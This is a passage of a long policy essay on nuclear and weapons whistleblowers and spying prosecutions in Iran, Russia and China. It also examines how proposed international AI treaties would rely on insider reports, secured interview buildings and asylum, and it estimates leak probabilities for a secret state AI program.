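It is also unclear whether the group was first. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2006) cites a December 2002 report by the journalist Mark Hibbs that American analysts had suspected both sites for about a year, based on satellite images and records of Iran's purchases. Hibbs wrote that the United States gave the IAEA the exact coordinates in mid-2002, a few weeks before the press conference. Reuters, however, reported that the IAEA did not know about Natanz when the group revealed it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?* reports that Israeli intelligence was widely believed to have passed the evidence to the MEK.

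These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The IAEA was unlikely to announce a confidential American briefing, so Reuters may have reported only what was public. Israel could have supplied the group with information that originally came from an insider. The mistake about Natanz could have come from either an insider or a foreign service, since a builder or supplier might have known where the plant was but not its purpose, and a foreign service might have passed on only part of what it knew. Hibbs's report does weaken the group's claim to have been indispensable.

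If there was an insider, speaking through the exiles protected that person well. Iranian investigators would have had to consider builders, suppliers, front-company staff and foreign satellites as possible sources, whereas Vanunu's photographs could have come only from someone with access to one restricted plant. Nobody outside the exile group could question its source as the Sunday Times had questioned Vanunu, but this mattered little at Natanz because inspectors could visit the site.

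In November 2004, the exile group alleged that the Pakistani nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan had given Iran a little highly enriched uranium and a Chinese warhead design. It also predicted, wrongly, that Iran would have a bomb by the middle of 2005. Iran called the allegations lies. Inspectors could not check the alleged transfers by visiting a building, and Pakistan had not let the IAEA question Khan. The group wanted to bring down the Iranian government, so outsiders also had to consider what it might have left out or exaggerated.

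The arrangement does not protect members of the MEK, the intermediary. Khaleej Times' *Iran executes former nuclear employee on spying charges* (2026) reports that Iran executed eight MEK members between 19 March and 22 April 2026, two of them on spying charges that the group called absurd.

### Shahram Amiri's return

Shahram Amiri, a nuclear researcher at a university linked to Iran's defence ministry, disappeared in June 2009 while on pilgrimage in Saudi Arabia. A year later he appeared in contradictory online videos filmed in the United States. In one he said he had come freely to study and desperately missed his son in Tehran, according to Snopes (2016). In interviews he said Saudi and American agents had kidnapped and held him. Firstpost recounts that he then walked into the Iranian interests section at Pakistan's embassy in Washington and demanded to go home.

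He landed in Tehran on 15 July 2010 and met reporters with his son in his arms. Iranian television broadcast the reunion as a happy one, but he then disappeared from public view.

American officials described the nuclear scientist Shahram Amiri as a willing source and said they had paid him about $5 million to leave Iran and provide information about its nuclear program, according to VOA News' *Iran Executes Nuclear Scientist for Spying for the US* (2016). Firstpost reports that he was still due to receive millions. Iran welcomed him back publicly, which fitted his story that he had been kidnapped. The welcome cannot have lasted long, because Fortune's *Iran Executes Nuclear Scientist for Spying for U.S* (2016), a Reuters report, dates his detention to his return in 2010. In August 2016 the judiciary's spokesman, Gholamhossein Mohseni Ejei, announced that Iran had hanged him for passing vital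 information to the United States.

The two governments eventually agreed on the main point, that Amiri gave the Americans information. His visit to the interests section makes it hard to believe that he was a prisoner at that point, though it does not show how he left Saudi Arabia. Neither government has published what he told the Americans, so it is impossible to say what his information changed.

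Amiri may have returned to Iran because of his family. His son, unlike Chang's children, had stayed in Tehran. *Iranian nuclear scientist executed* (Physics Today, 2016) summarises a Guardian account that leaves open whether he returned willingly or because someone had threatened his relatives. Both are possible, since a small threat could be enough to bring home a father who missed his son. Like Hussein Kamel, he returned to a state he had reason to fear, but Iran did not execute him until six years later.

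Amiri's mother told BBC Persian that she had visited him the day before his execution, which reportedly took place on 3 August. According to *Iranian Authorities Execute Nuclear Scientist* (2016), by the Norway-based group Iran Human Rights, she also said that he had lived in difficult conditions in prison and had not had a fair legal process. Ejei said that Amiri had access to a lawyer and that a higher court had reviewed the sentence. Since the trial was secret, outsiders cannot check either account.

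ISNA's *Iran executes ex-nuclear whistleblower* (2016) uses a surprisingly favourable word, "whistleblower", for a man whom the state had just hanged as a spy. If the American account is right, he was a defector. He is not known to have told the public anything about Iran's nuclear program.

### The spying executions of 2025 and 2026

Executions in Iran for spying for Israel became much more frequent in 2025. Iran fought a twelve-day war with Israel that June, and a longer one with Israel and the United States began on 28 February 2026. Iran Human Rights' *Ali Ardestani First Person to be Hanged for Israel Espionage in 2026* (2026) lists 13 men executed on such charges between 30 April 2025 and the end of the year. At least two of them worked in the nuclear program.

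In early August 2025, Iran hanged Rouzbeh Vadi, a reactor engineer who worked at a research institute of its Atomic Energy Organization, for passing nuclear information to Mossad, including information about a scientist whom Israel had killed in the June war. In a confession broadcast on state television, he said he had sent material on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, which he called key facilities, according to another Reuters report, *Man executed by Iran for nuclear espionage was nuclear scientist* (ThePrint, 2025). Iran International reported that, according to the judiciary, Vadi had worked for payment and the authorities had watched him after a trip to Vienna, where the IAEA has its headquarters.

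The only published evidence was the confession and the judiciary's account. Outsiders could confirm that Vadi knew some of the scientists who died, because he had written a paper with them in 2011, but any colleague would have known them too. *Iran executes nuclear expert Dr. Roozbeh Vadi for alleged collaboration with Mossad* (2025), by the Kurdish human rights group Hengaw, describes a secret execution without a last family visit.

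Iran's judiciary did not name the second man when it announced in October 2025 that it had hanged him in Qom for spying for Israel. A few days later, Hengaw (2025) identified him as Javad Naeimi, an engineer at Natanz. The province's chief justice said that the man had contacted Israeli intelligence for "personal and professional reasons", met a Mossad officer and sent confidential information online. According to Iran International's *Iran executes man accused of spying for Israel in Qom* (2025), the contact began in October 2023 and he was arrested four months later. Officials did not describe the information or release any documents.

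Iran hanged Mehdi Farid on 22 April 2026. Accounts of where he worked conflict. The judiciary said he was a manager in the Passive Defence Organisation, a civil defence body, which denied that he had ever held a position there. Two human rights groups said he worked for the Atomic Energy Organization. The charge was that he had tried to infect a secret defence body's computer network on Mossad's instructions and had passed on details of its buildings, guards and employees. According to Charter 97, a Belarusian news site, the published evidence was again a confession.

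Hengaw gives a very different account, in which Farid refused to work with people linked to Israel, reported them to the atomic agency's security office and handed over their money. Outsiders can't check this account, but if it is true, following the rules did not protect him. A court first sentenced Farid to ten years in prison. The prosecutor appealed, and in July 2025, a month after the war with Israel, a retrial ended in a death sentence.

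Iran hanged Esmail Fekri in June 2025 after charging him with giving Israel secret nuclear, missile and naval information. He had no government job, according to Iran Human Rights' *Esmail Fekri Hanged for Israel Espionage After 2 Years on Death Row*. An informed source told the group that his trial in Tehran lasted ten minutes and that he had no lawyer. The authorities did not publicly explain how he obtained the secrets, though he might have got them from someone else.

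If the published accounts are right, all four men were in custody more than a year before the June 2025 war. Vadi was arrested about 18 months before his death, which puts his arrest in early 2024, around the same time as Naeimi's. The four could have supplied older information that Israel used later, such as where a colleague worked, but any fresh intelligence in the months before the strikes must have come from elsewhere. Wartime anger probably influenced the punishments more than any new findings about the men, and Farid's second sentence is the clearest sign of this.

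Some of the accused may well have spied. Israel must have had good intelligence to kill several nuclear scientists in 2025, and some of it may have come from people inside the program. No one can tell from the public record which of the accused provided it. Human rights organisations have documented allegations that Iranian interrogators obtain confessions through torture, long solitary confinement and threats against relatives. Revolutionary Courts, which usually hear spying cases, do not make all their evidence public.

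In September 2026, Iran announced that it had executed Hossein Pedaran over information about missile sites in Isfahan. The judiciary's news agency claimed that he first offered his services to the CIA, which did not answer, and then approached Mossad. According to NewsX's *He Contacted CIA First, Then Mossad*, nobody could independently verify these allegations, and the agency had published no evidence for them.

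### Treason at a Siberian institute

Russia has also applied its treason law to scientists who are not known to have revealed anything. Valery Zvegintsev, who is 82, founded a laboratory at the Khristianovich Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk. He studied how air behaves at hypersonic speeds, which are more than five times the speed of sound. Such research helps engineers design missiles, and Russia has used hypersonic missiles in its war with Ukraine. Police arrested Zvegintsev in April 2023 and later that year arrested Vladislav Galkin, 71, who taught at a university in Tomsk and regularly wrote papers with him.

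On 5 May 2026 a Novosibirsk court convicted both men of treason and sentenced each to 12 and a half years in a penal colony. Two of Zvegintsev's colleagues had received longer sentences in 2024, 15 years for Alexander Shiplyuk, the institute's former director, and 14 for Anatoly Maslov. The Straits Times' *Two more Russian hypersonic scientists are convicted of treason*, a Reuters report, counts at least ten treason cases against hypersonics scientists in a decade.

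The exact charges against Zvegintsev and Galkin remain secret. The Moscow Times' *Novosibirsk Court Jails 2 Hypersonic Researchers for Treason* (2026) reports that the state news agency TASS, citing people in the Russian Academy of Sciences, linked the case to a gas dynamics article in an Iranian journal. If that is right, the two men published openly in a country friendly to Moscow.

Both scientists pleaded not guilty. Their supporters say the security services had cleared the scientists' publications and foreign travel in advance. In an open letter in 2023, colleagues at the institute wrote that an expert commission had repeatedly checked the material for restricted information and found none, according to the Siberian news site Sibnet. Prosecutors may have evidence of something else, but the trial was closed to the public from autumn 2024, so outsiders cannot assess it.

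This is a harsher standard than the one Mirzayanov faced, since he deliberately exposed a secret and still went free. A Russian scientist who submits a paper for clearance today cannot rely on the approval if investigators later object. In their letter, quoted in The Insider's *Two Russian physicists working in hypersonic research jailed for 12.5 years*, the colleagues warned that "any article or presentation could become grounds for charges of treason".

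The prosecutions also discourage the foreign travel and study that helped Pasechnik and Chang to get out. A scientist who avoids foreign conferences and co-authors has fewer chances to be recruited, but also fewer to report a real violation. The prosecutions harm Russian science too. The institute's staff said that the cases were deterring young people from entering the field.

The two men's appeal opened behind closed doors on 29 October 2026. Kommersant (2026), a Russian business newspaper, reported that the court ordered a medical examination of Galkin and adjourned. His relatives say he has an illness that legally prevents him from serving the sentence. In July a Moscow judge had ordered the detention of a space researcher on treason charges, The Moscow Times reported in *Moscow Judge Orders Detention of Space Researcher on Treason Allegations* (2026).

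### The accusation against General Zhang

In late January 2026 China's defence ministry announced an investigation of General Zhang Youxia for violating the law and party discipline. As a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, he ranked directly below President Xi Jinping in the armed forces. The Wall Street Journal then reported that he was accused of giving the United States technical information about China's nuclear weapons.

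The Journal's sources had attended a closed briefing for senior officers shortly before the announcement, according to Ynetnews' *Drama in China*. They said that some of the evidence came from Gu Jun, the former head of the state company that runs China's civilian and military nuclear work. The investigation of Gu had supposedly linked Zhang to a security breach, but the officers heard no details of the breach.

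This is weak evidence that Zhang leaked anything. At best, the sources accurately repeated what Chinese officials told them, and the officials may have relied on Gu, who was under investigation and had reason to blame someone more powerful. The officials also had a motive to make the charge as serious as possible, because they had to explain to senior officers why Xi was removing a man those officers had served under. However, the briefing was secret, which makes it less likely that the story was meant only for the public.

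According to the Greek news site Zougla, the Chinese embassy in Washington did not address the nuclear allegation in its reply to the Journal. The embassy's spokesman said the investigation showed the party's zero tolerance of corruption.

On 21 September the Communist Party expelled Zhang and General Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, and both men also lost their military status. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) gave the reason as serious violations of discipline and law. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, state television read out findings that accused them of disloyalty, forming cliques and taking enormous sums of money. The part of the findings that LB.ua quotes does not mention a nuclear leak.

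The silence could mean that investigators found no leak, or that the party did not want to admit that one of its highest officers had given nuclear secrets to its main rival. If the story is true, Zhang would count as a spy or secret source, since nobody has suggested he was trying to expose wrongdoing.

The party has referred both men to military prosecutors. In May two former defence ministers received death sentences suspended for two years, so Zhang could face a severe penalty. If a military court tries him in secret, the public may never learn whether the charges include the alleged leak.

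## How proposed AI agreements would use whistleblowers, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, researchers have published several plans for international AI agreements that would rely partly on insiders to report their own governments. The most ambitious would ban retaliation and promise asylum to the insider's family, which none of the three main weapons treaties does. No government has adopted any of these plans, so the best available test is to compare them with how states have treated insiders in the past.

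### What an agreement would limit

Training is the stage at which an AI system learns from data, and for the most capable systems it takes thousands of specialized chips. Most proposals would limit the size of training runs and make governments declare the data centers that hold the chips. Some would also ban research that lets developers build stronger systems with the same chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty of this kind, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. The treaty would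 also forbid anyone to keep the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

Large data centers use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat, so satellites and electricity records may reveal them. But *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that a state could hide one by building it underground, pumping its heat into a lake or putting it inside a power station. A state could also divide the training among many small sites. Even when outsiders know where a data center is, they may not know what its chips are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states cannot reliably learn the details of each other's computing without cooperation.

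Research is harder still to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the new methods behind two leading models with fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would probably need more chips eventually.

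### What the proposals say about insiders

Wasil and colleagues sorted ten ways of detecting violations by how much cooperation each needs from the suspected state. They put whistleblowers in the group that needs none, along with satellites and customs records. A government could encourage reports with whistleblower protection laws for the technology industry, rewards for verified information, anonymous channels, legal and job support, and agreements to protect people across borders. They recognised that a determined state might stop its employees from contacting anyone, and suggested regular interviews in person, an idea they credit to Mauricio Baker, a researcher at RAND. But the state could also refuse the interviews, so this remedy would need its cooperation.

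A few months later, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assumed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the likely violator would be a well-resourced government. They proposed guaranteed asylum for whistleblowers, reporting channels that could withstand intense state surveillance, and interviews in neutral places. They rated whistleblower programs and interviews as highly feasible within a year, but expected many of their technical methods to take several years to develop.

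Harack and colleagues focus mostly on hardware. They think states cannot yet verify rules on data center computing but could after about five years of serious work, using monitoring devices in the data centers and a facility that both sides trust. If they are right, an agreement signed soon would have to depend mostly on inspectors, intelligence agencies and insiders for its first years.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, gives insiders a larger role and explains how a reporting system might work. It describes six layers of verification. Three use devices in or around the chips, and the other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that a state that fooled one would still have to fool the rest. Insiders would also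 protect the technical layers, because a state would need people to tamper with chips or sensors, and those people could report it.

The draft treaty of November 2025 turned these ideas into legal obligations. Its Article X would protect anyone who in good faith gives credible information about a violation, including officials, contractors and suppliers, along with their family members and close associates. It would prohibit reprisals including dismissal, threats, criminal charges, imprisonment, physical violence and restrictions on movement, and would void any secrecy contract that prevents a report. Governments would have to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, issue them travel documents and help them leave. Scher and colleagues wrote these clauses because they found nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or its safeguards that would protect an informant from government retaliation.

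Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on research. He ranks whistleblowers first for finding secret projects and concludes that they and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective methods. He also wants national leaders to declare publicly that joining a secret project is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders. This would partly answer Portnoy's worry about contradictory orders, because a manager would find it harder to claim that the leadership wanted silence.

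These six proposals are weaker evidence of a consensus than their number suggests, because Aaron Scher is an author of four of them and Baker's idea of regular interviews had already appeared in Wasil and colleagues' paper. Melman, Clark and Sohn proposed duties to report, rewards and asylum decades ago, as part of what Rotblat later called societal verification. The AI proposals add a practical method for letting a closely watched employee talk.

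### The building near the office

Baker and colleagues start with how a whistleblower could get a message out. Encrypted internet services can protect a message on its way, but they do little for someone whose computer the state has already compromised or who works in front of a camera. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the verifying side secure a building near the company's offices, and that the agreement oblige the suspected state to send relevant employees there regularly. Someone with a violation to report would wait for their next visit.

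Sending every employee would be impractical at the largest suppliers, such as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business, which each employ around 100,000 people. The state would send mainly the most relevant staff, so it could try to leave out those who know too much. To catch this, the verifying side would look up researchers' publications and social media, test whether visitors know what their jobs require, and judge whether the number of staff is normal for the work. Under the proposal, impostors could also report the deception themselves, but this seems optimistic because a state would presumably choose them for their loyalty. A researcher recruited straight from university into a secret project might have no public record, so an online search would not reveal that they had been left out.

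Every visit would last the same length of time, so a long conversation would not expose anyone. During the visit, the employee could check the employer's official declarations. The company would first load a computer with material such as training code and a record of which projects used which chips. A representative of each side would supervise the employee, but neither could see the screen. The employee would then say whether the declarations matched the work they knew. The verifying side could also extract a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the data changes, to confirm that the company had made the same claims elsewhere.

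This check would help where compartmentalization keeps people from understanding what they are part of. Suppose an engineer remembers a project using 5,000 chips all spring, and the declaration lists 500. The engineer may not know that anyone has broken a treaty, but the mismatch is enough to start an inquiry. In the weapons cases, insiders had to work out for themselves that something was wrong. A state could still defeat the check by making sure everyone who sees the real figures is willing to lie.

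The proposal also includes limits meant to reassure the state under suspicion. Employees could describe a possible violation in general terms, with enough detail for inspectors to investigate, but they could not hand over models, data or code, so inspectors would have to find their own proof. The two sides would agree in advance what the verifying side may ask. Under these rules Vanunu could have described the underground plant but probably could not have delivered his photographs.

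Baker and colleagues suggest encouraging reports through training, tests of whether staff know the rules, public statements from leaders that reporting is legitimate, payments and asylum. They would pay only when someone can independently confirm the allegation, which should discourage fabrications like Curveball's. They say much less about asylum and leave the details of getting an insider out of the country to others.

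### Who would know about a violation

Baker and colleagues also listed the employees likely to know about each kind of cheating. The table below rearranges their list by type of employee.

| Who might know | False claims about a declared project | Undeclared work in a known data center | A secret data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and engineers on the project | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officials and managers who order or coordinate it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
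| Specialists who defeat monitoring devices, if there are any | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff who manage or maintain the data center | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Designers and builders of the data center | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Suppliers of chips, energy and equipment | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Finance, procurement and legal staff | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

A secret data center has the most potential witnesses, though many would know little. Their limited knowledge matters less than it did at Natanz, where the exile group knew the site but mistook its purpose, because an agreement that requires governments to declare every large collection of chips makes the undeclared building itself a violation. An electrician could report a hall full of servers at an address missing from the official list without knowing what the servers compute.

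False claims about a declared project would be much harder to expose, because inspectors would find the chips where they should be, and perhaps only the researchers and their superiors would know that the declared purpose was untrue. A state would probably prefer this kind of cheating if it could fool the monitoring devices. Fooling them would take specialists in hardware security, and one academic told the authors that only a handful of American groups are very good at attacking hardware. The verifying side might therefore be able to offer most of the leading experts a chance to report.

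### Before anyone is suspected

The routine visits would solve a problem that UN inspectors faced in Iraq in 2003, when the government knew which scientists the inspectors wanted to see alone. If hundreds of employees visit the same building for the same length of time, the state cannot tell from the visits who has spoken, so it does not know whom to dismiss, whose passport to take or which family to threaten.

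This protection weakens once the verifying side acts on a report. Suppose 300 employees have visited in a year, and inspectors then ask to see a particular basement. If only ten of the visitors knew about it, the state has ten suspects, and a state that convicts people on confessions alone could arrest all ten. The CIA had to get Chang out of Taiwan for a similar reason. The verifying side could wait until a satellite image or a purchase record gave it another reason to look, but the violation would continue in the meantime.

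Equal visits also limit how much an insider can explain. Pasechnik and Vanunu each answered questions for weeks or months, but Baker and colleagues envisage brief visits, and an employee who took extra time would stand out. Most reports would therefore be tips for inspectors to follow up, although someone who visited regularly could add details each time.

It is also unclear what would happen when the employee returns to work. Like the Iraqi scientists who asked for a tape recorder, the employee might want proof of what they had not said. Baker and colleagues want the employer to be able to learn from employees whether the verifying side pressed them for trade secrets. This protects the company fairly, but it also gives the state a legitimate reason to question people about their visits. Security officers could ask about far more than trade secrets, and someone who had reported a violation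 would have to lie to them. Banning such questions would protect the employee better but make it harder for the company to learn of spying.

Proposals differ on whether the state should be present at interviews. Scher and Thiergart want interviews held in neutral places. The 2025 draft treaty allows the researcher's home state to oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, and Scher kept that option in 2026. Few people would accuse their government in front of one of its officials. An overseen interview might still reveal an inconsistency, but it could not replace a private one.

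### After the state finds out

Of the six proposals, the draft treaty goes furthest in protecting insiders whom the state has identified. On paper, it covers nearly everything states did in the weapons cases. Israel's travel ban on Vanunu would count as a restriction on movement, and a threat against Amiri's son, if there was one, would break the clause on relatives. Chang's family would have qualified for asylum.

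The family clause is valuable because fear for relatives can keep insiders quiet, as Obeidi said it had kept him. It goes further than Resolution 1441, which did not promise Iraqi scientists asylum. But asylum helps only those who can leave. The draft requires governments to provide travel documents and arrange transit, and the whistleblower's own government would still have to let them go. The clause covers "family members and close associates" without saying how far the family extends, and even a generous definition would probably leave out someone the state could reach.

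Scher and colleagues think the 1951 Refugee Convention, which protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, might need an amendment or an extra agreement to cover reports about AI. They also cite two American precedents. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with weapons expertise. Both laws served American interests as well as those of the people admitted. Their limits show that such offers can be selective, and a host country might prefer a leading researcher to an electrician who reported a server hall.

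The draft treaty would not fully protect whistleblowers from prosecution. It forbids criminal charges for making a report, but a state could charge the insider with corruption, or with spying unrelated to the agreement, and try the case in secret. Outsiders would then have to show that the report was the real reason for the charge. A government could also leave the agreement after 12 months' notice. The withdrawal article requires it to give up its covered chips but does not mention the people who reported it. Even without a withdrawal, a new government might reopen old cases. In Russia, official clearance has not reliably protected scientists from prosecution years later, and a whistleblower would be relying on a similar promise.

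The ban on physical violence and imprisonment would also cover abduction and killing abroad. Article X protects the whistleblower's identity but does not say how a host country should guard someone whose identity is already known. Killing people abroad was already illegal, and this did not prevent Henry Liu's murder in California. A treaty could add penalties such as sanctions or the loss of chips. Whether that would deter a government depends on how much it has to lose, as it did for Taiwan, which left Chang alone in Idaho.

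Reporting through official channels at home could be dangerous too. The draft asks each government to set up its own channel, connected to the international one. These national channels could work well where courts are independent, but reporting through official channels did not save Farid in Iran, if one human rights group's account of his case is right. An insider whose own government is the violator would be safer going straight to the international body.

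### What the accused state would control

Baker and colleagues say outsiders could run a whistleblower program without the suspected state's cooperation, but acknowledge that some of its most important parts require it. The state has to allow the building, send its employees, let them speak privately, give them declarations to check and obey the ban on retaliation. Other governments can offer asylum, pay rewards and run anonymous channels on their own. Chang, Pasechnik and Vanunu got information out without their governments' permission, so an agreement that broke down would leave insiders in roughly the same position.

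Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could treat a state's refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they can in nuclear safeguards, or that the agreement could make refusal an offence. Either would put more pressure on a state than the absence of a whistleblower does. But a government may refuse because it fears spies, wants to protect military secrets or resents the demand. Iraq discouraged private interviews in the winter of 2003 and turned out to have no stockpiles. Refusal justifies a closer look, though treating it as proof could lead to a serious mistake.

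The draft treaty gives the United States and China even more control over what happens to a report, because they would be the first members of its Executive Council. A challenge inspection would require consensus in that council, and Article X makes no exception for a member accused of cheating. Either government could therefore block an inspection of its own secret data center. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless its council votes to stop it.

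An earlier version of the draft appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence. Article X of that version has almost identical protections for whistleblowers but lets a majority of the council approve an inspection. If the council had more than two members, the others could outvote the accused country. The later draft requires consensus, which may make the treaty easier for Washington and Beijing to accept but makes a report about either of them much less likely to lead to an inspection.

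The later version adds another risk by requiring its technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, including reports, unfiltered. Another clause tells the same body to protect whistleblowers' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary. The two clauses conflict when a Chinese engineer reports a Chinese project. Even if the body removed the engineer's name, the Chinese government could read the report and work out who had known its contents. A fairly easy fix would be to exempt whistleblower reports from the sharing rule when they concern the government that would receive them. Without that exemption, an insider in either country would be safer going to the other country's intelligence service.

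The council would also decide whether a government had mistreated a whistleblower. It could then demand more monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend measures up to and including military action. These penalties would be serious for a small country, but for the United States or China they would depend on how the council handled a case against one of its founders. None of them would free an imprisoned whistleblower.

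### Paying people to report on their country

Wasil and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Scher all suggest rewarding whistleblowers and cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission pays people who report financial fraud between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, and Scher puts the total since 2010 at more than $2 billion. In 2018, three people who had exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million after the bank paid $415 million to settle the case.

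The comparison with Merrill Lynch is limited because the bank could dismiss an employee but not try one for treason, and the government that paid the reward was also enforcing the law against the bank. Under the draft treaty, the accused would be a government. Fines could not fund the rewards, because the treaty's penalties do not include them. Szilard imagined the accused government paying the informant, which seems unlikely to work if that government is already hiding a program. A fund paid for by other states would be more practical, but the informant would then be taking money from foreigners.

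Scher and colleagues mention financial incentives in their notes to Article IX, but Article X, which sets out the protections, has no payment clause. They explain that payment could make reports more likely but "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries". Iran's judiciary accused Vadi of working for payment. A state that already treats contact with foreigners as suspicious could present a legitimate reward as payment for spying, and many of its citizens might believe it.

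A government could also reasonably object to the secured building, because if a rival could meet its AI researchers regularly and in private, the rival's intelligence officers would want to use the meetings for recruitment. The CIA had to seek Chang out, but under this arrangement people like him would come to the interviewers. To address this, Baker and colleagues propose limits on what interviewers can ask and what researchers can disclose. They also suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to do the interviews. Both measures would help, but neither could stop an interviewer from noticing which visitors seemed unhappy and passing on their names.

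The first agreement need not include payment. Asylum, protection for relatives and a private room are easier to defend than payment because they are meant to keep people safe, and several insiders in the weapons cases did not act mainly for money. But a researcher who flees may lose a career as well as a home. Helping insiders with housing and work after they arrive would look less like a bribe than giving them a percentage of a penalty, and the help could begin before inspectors had confirmed the report.

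Baker and colleagues have a more basic doubt about the design. A state could give the forbidden work to a small group of people, vet them carefully and monitor them, perhaps for ordinary security reasons. These people might visit the building every month and say nothing. Baker and colleagues write that countermeasures may exist, but they are unsure that money, asylum and training would overcome a serious effort to divide up the work and choose loyal staff. They rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programs as unclear because it depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are.

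## How likely a report from inside a state AI program would be

The weapons cases allow a rough estimate of how likely insiders are to report a secret AI program. Suppose each insider has the same small chance, r, of reporting in any given year. If n people know the secret for t years, the expected number of reports is r·n·t, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−r·n·t).

Vanunu is the only person known to have gone public from a plant at Dimona where about 150 people worked for about 20 years. That is one report in about 3,000 person-years. A secret AI project with 300 people, roughly the number OpenAI credited for its GPT-4 model, would accumulate 600 person-years in two years. At Dimona's rate, it would produce an expected 0.2 reports, or an 18% chance of at least one.

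### The Soviet figure depends on who knew

The Soviet biological weapons program gives a far lower rate. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Ken Alibek put Biopreparat's workforce at about 40,000. The first decree behind the expanded program was issued in 1973, and its first defector, Pasechnik, left 16 years later. That makes one report in 640,000 person-years, and a 0.1% chance for the AI project. Other counts put the staff nearer 30,000, which would raise the rate to one in 480,000 but barely change the chance. Alibek put the whole program, including the Defence Ministry's institutes and the Agriculture Ministry's scientists, at about 70,000 people.

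A Biopreparat mechanic who thought he was working in a vaccine factory had nothing to report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 well-known whistleblowers, most of them American, and found that at least 90% understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. The calculation should therefore count only the people who knew what the work was for. Nobody has published that number for Biopreparat. It had about 9,000 scientists and engineers, and the Federation of American Scientists estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 of its scientists were experts on deadly pathogens, who almost certainly knew the purpose.

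| Who counts as an insider | Person-years per known report | Chance of a report from 300 people in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Dimona's underground plant, to 1986 | 3,000 | 18% |
| Biopreparat's pathogen experts | 16,000 to 32,000 | 2% to 4% |
| All Biopreparat scientists and engineers | 144,000 | 0.4% |
| All Biopreparat staff | 640,000 | 0.1% |
| The whole Soviet program | 1,120,000 | 0.05% |

Counting only the pathogen experts cuts the gap between the two programs from about 200-fold to between 5-fold and 11-fold. The remaining gap could reflect harsher Soviet policing or chance. The pathogen experts are only a stand-in for everyone who knew the program's purpose, since an engineer designing bomblets would have understood it too. Alibek also described the program late in its life, and it was presumably smaller in the 1970s, so the Soviet rows probably overstate person-years.

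### One event in each program

Each of these rates rests on a single disclosure. If reports arrive at random, as the formula assumes, one report after 3,000 person-years is compatible with any rate from about one per 800 person-years to one per 120,000. The best single guess from Dimona is an 18% chance of a report from the AI project, but the chance could be anywhere from 0.5% to 52%.

The calculation also ends when Vanunu spoke, so it overstates how often Dimona has leaked. No one else there is known to have spoken out in the 40 years since. If the plant kept a staff of about 150, one report in 60 years is a rate of 1 per 9,000 staff-years, and the chance of a report from the AI project drops to 6%. Israel's treatment of Vanunu may explain some of the later silence, but one case does not always silence everyone else. In at least 67% of Beri and Baker's cases the organisation had faced an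 earlier whistleblower, and in at least 53% it faced another later.

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses a similar formula, with leak rates calculated from three American secrets that came out. The rate was about 1 in 245,000 per person per year for the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, which involved up to 30,000 people. It was 1 in 238,000 for the Tuskegee experiment, in which doctors left men's syphilis untreated, and 1 in 4,100 for a scandal over FBI forensic work, which involved at most 500 people. The first two rates would give the AI project about a 0.25% chance of a leak, and the third would give it a 14% chance.

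In both his results and the weapons cases, the smallest group has the highest rate. This is mostly an artefact. When each secret supplies exactly one disclosure, the rate is roughly 1 divided by the person-years, so a small program that leaks once will always appear to have a high rate. Small programs that never leaked would bring the average down, but outsiders do not know about them. Beri and Baker admit the same bias in their sample, which contains only people whose reports succeeded and became famous.

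In a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes states that his model treats leaks as independent events. Colleagues in a secret laboratory are not independent, because they all fear the same security service. Suppose that half of all secret projects are so frightening that nobody in them will ever report, and that people in the other half report at twice Dimona's rate. The average rate is unchanged, but the chance of a report can never exceed 50%, however many people a project employs. For 300 people the difference is small (16% instead of 18%), but for 1,250 people the chance falls from 57% to 41%.

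The true rate must be higher than the one in the table because some reports stay secret, but nobody outside the intelligence services can say how much higher. Chang informed the CIA for four years before anyone outside the two governments' inner circles heard of him, and the Federation of American Scientists mentions other Biopreparat defectors whose names have never been made public. An inspectorate would care about these private reports as much as public ones.

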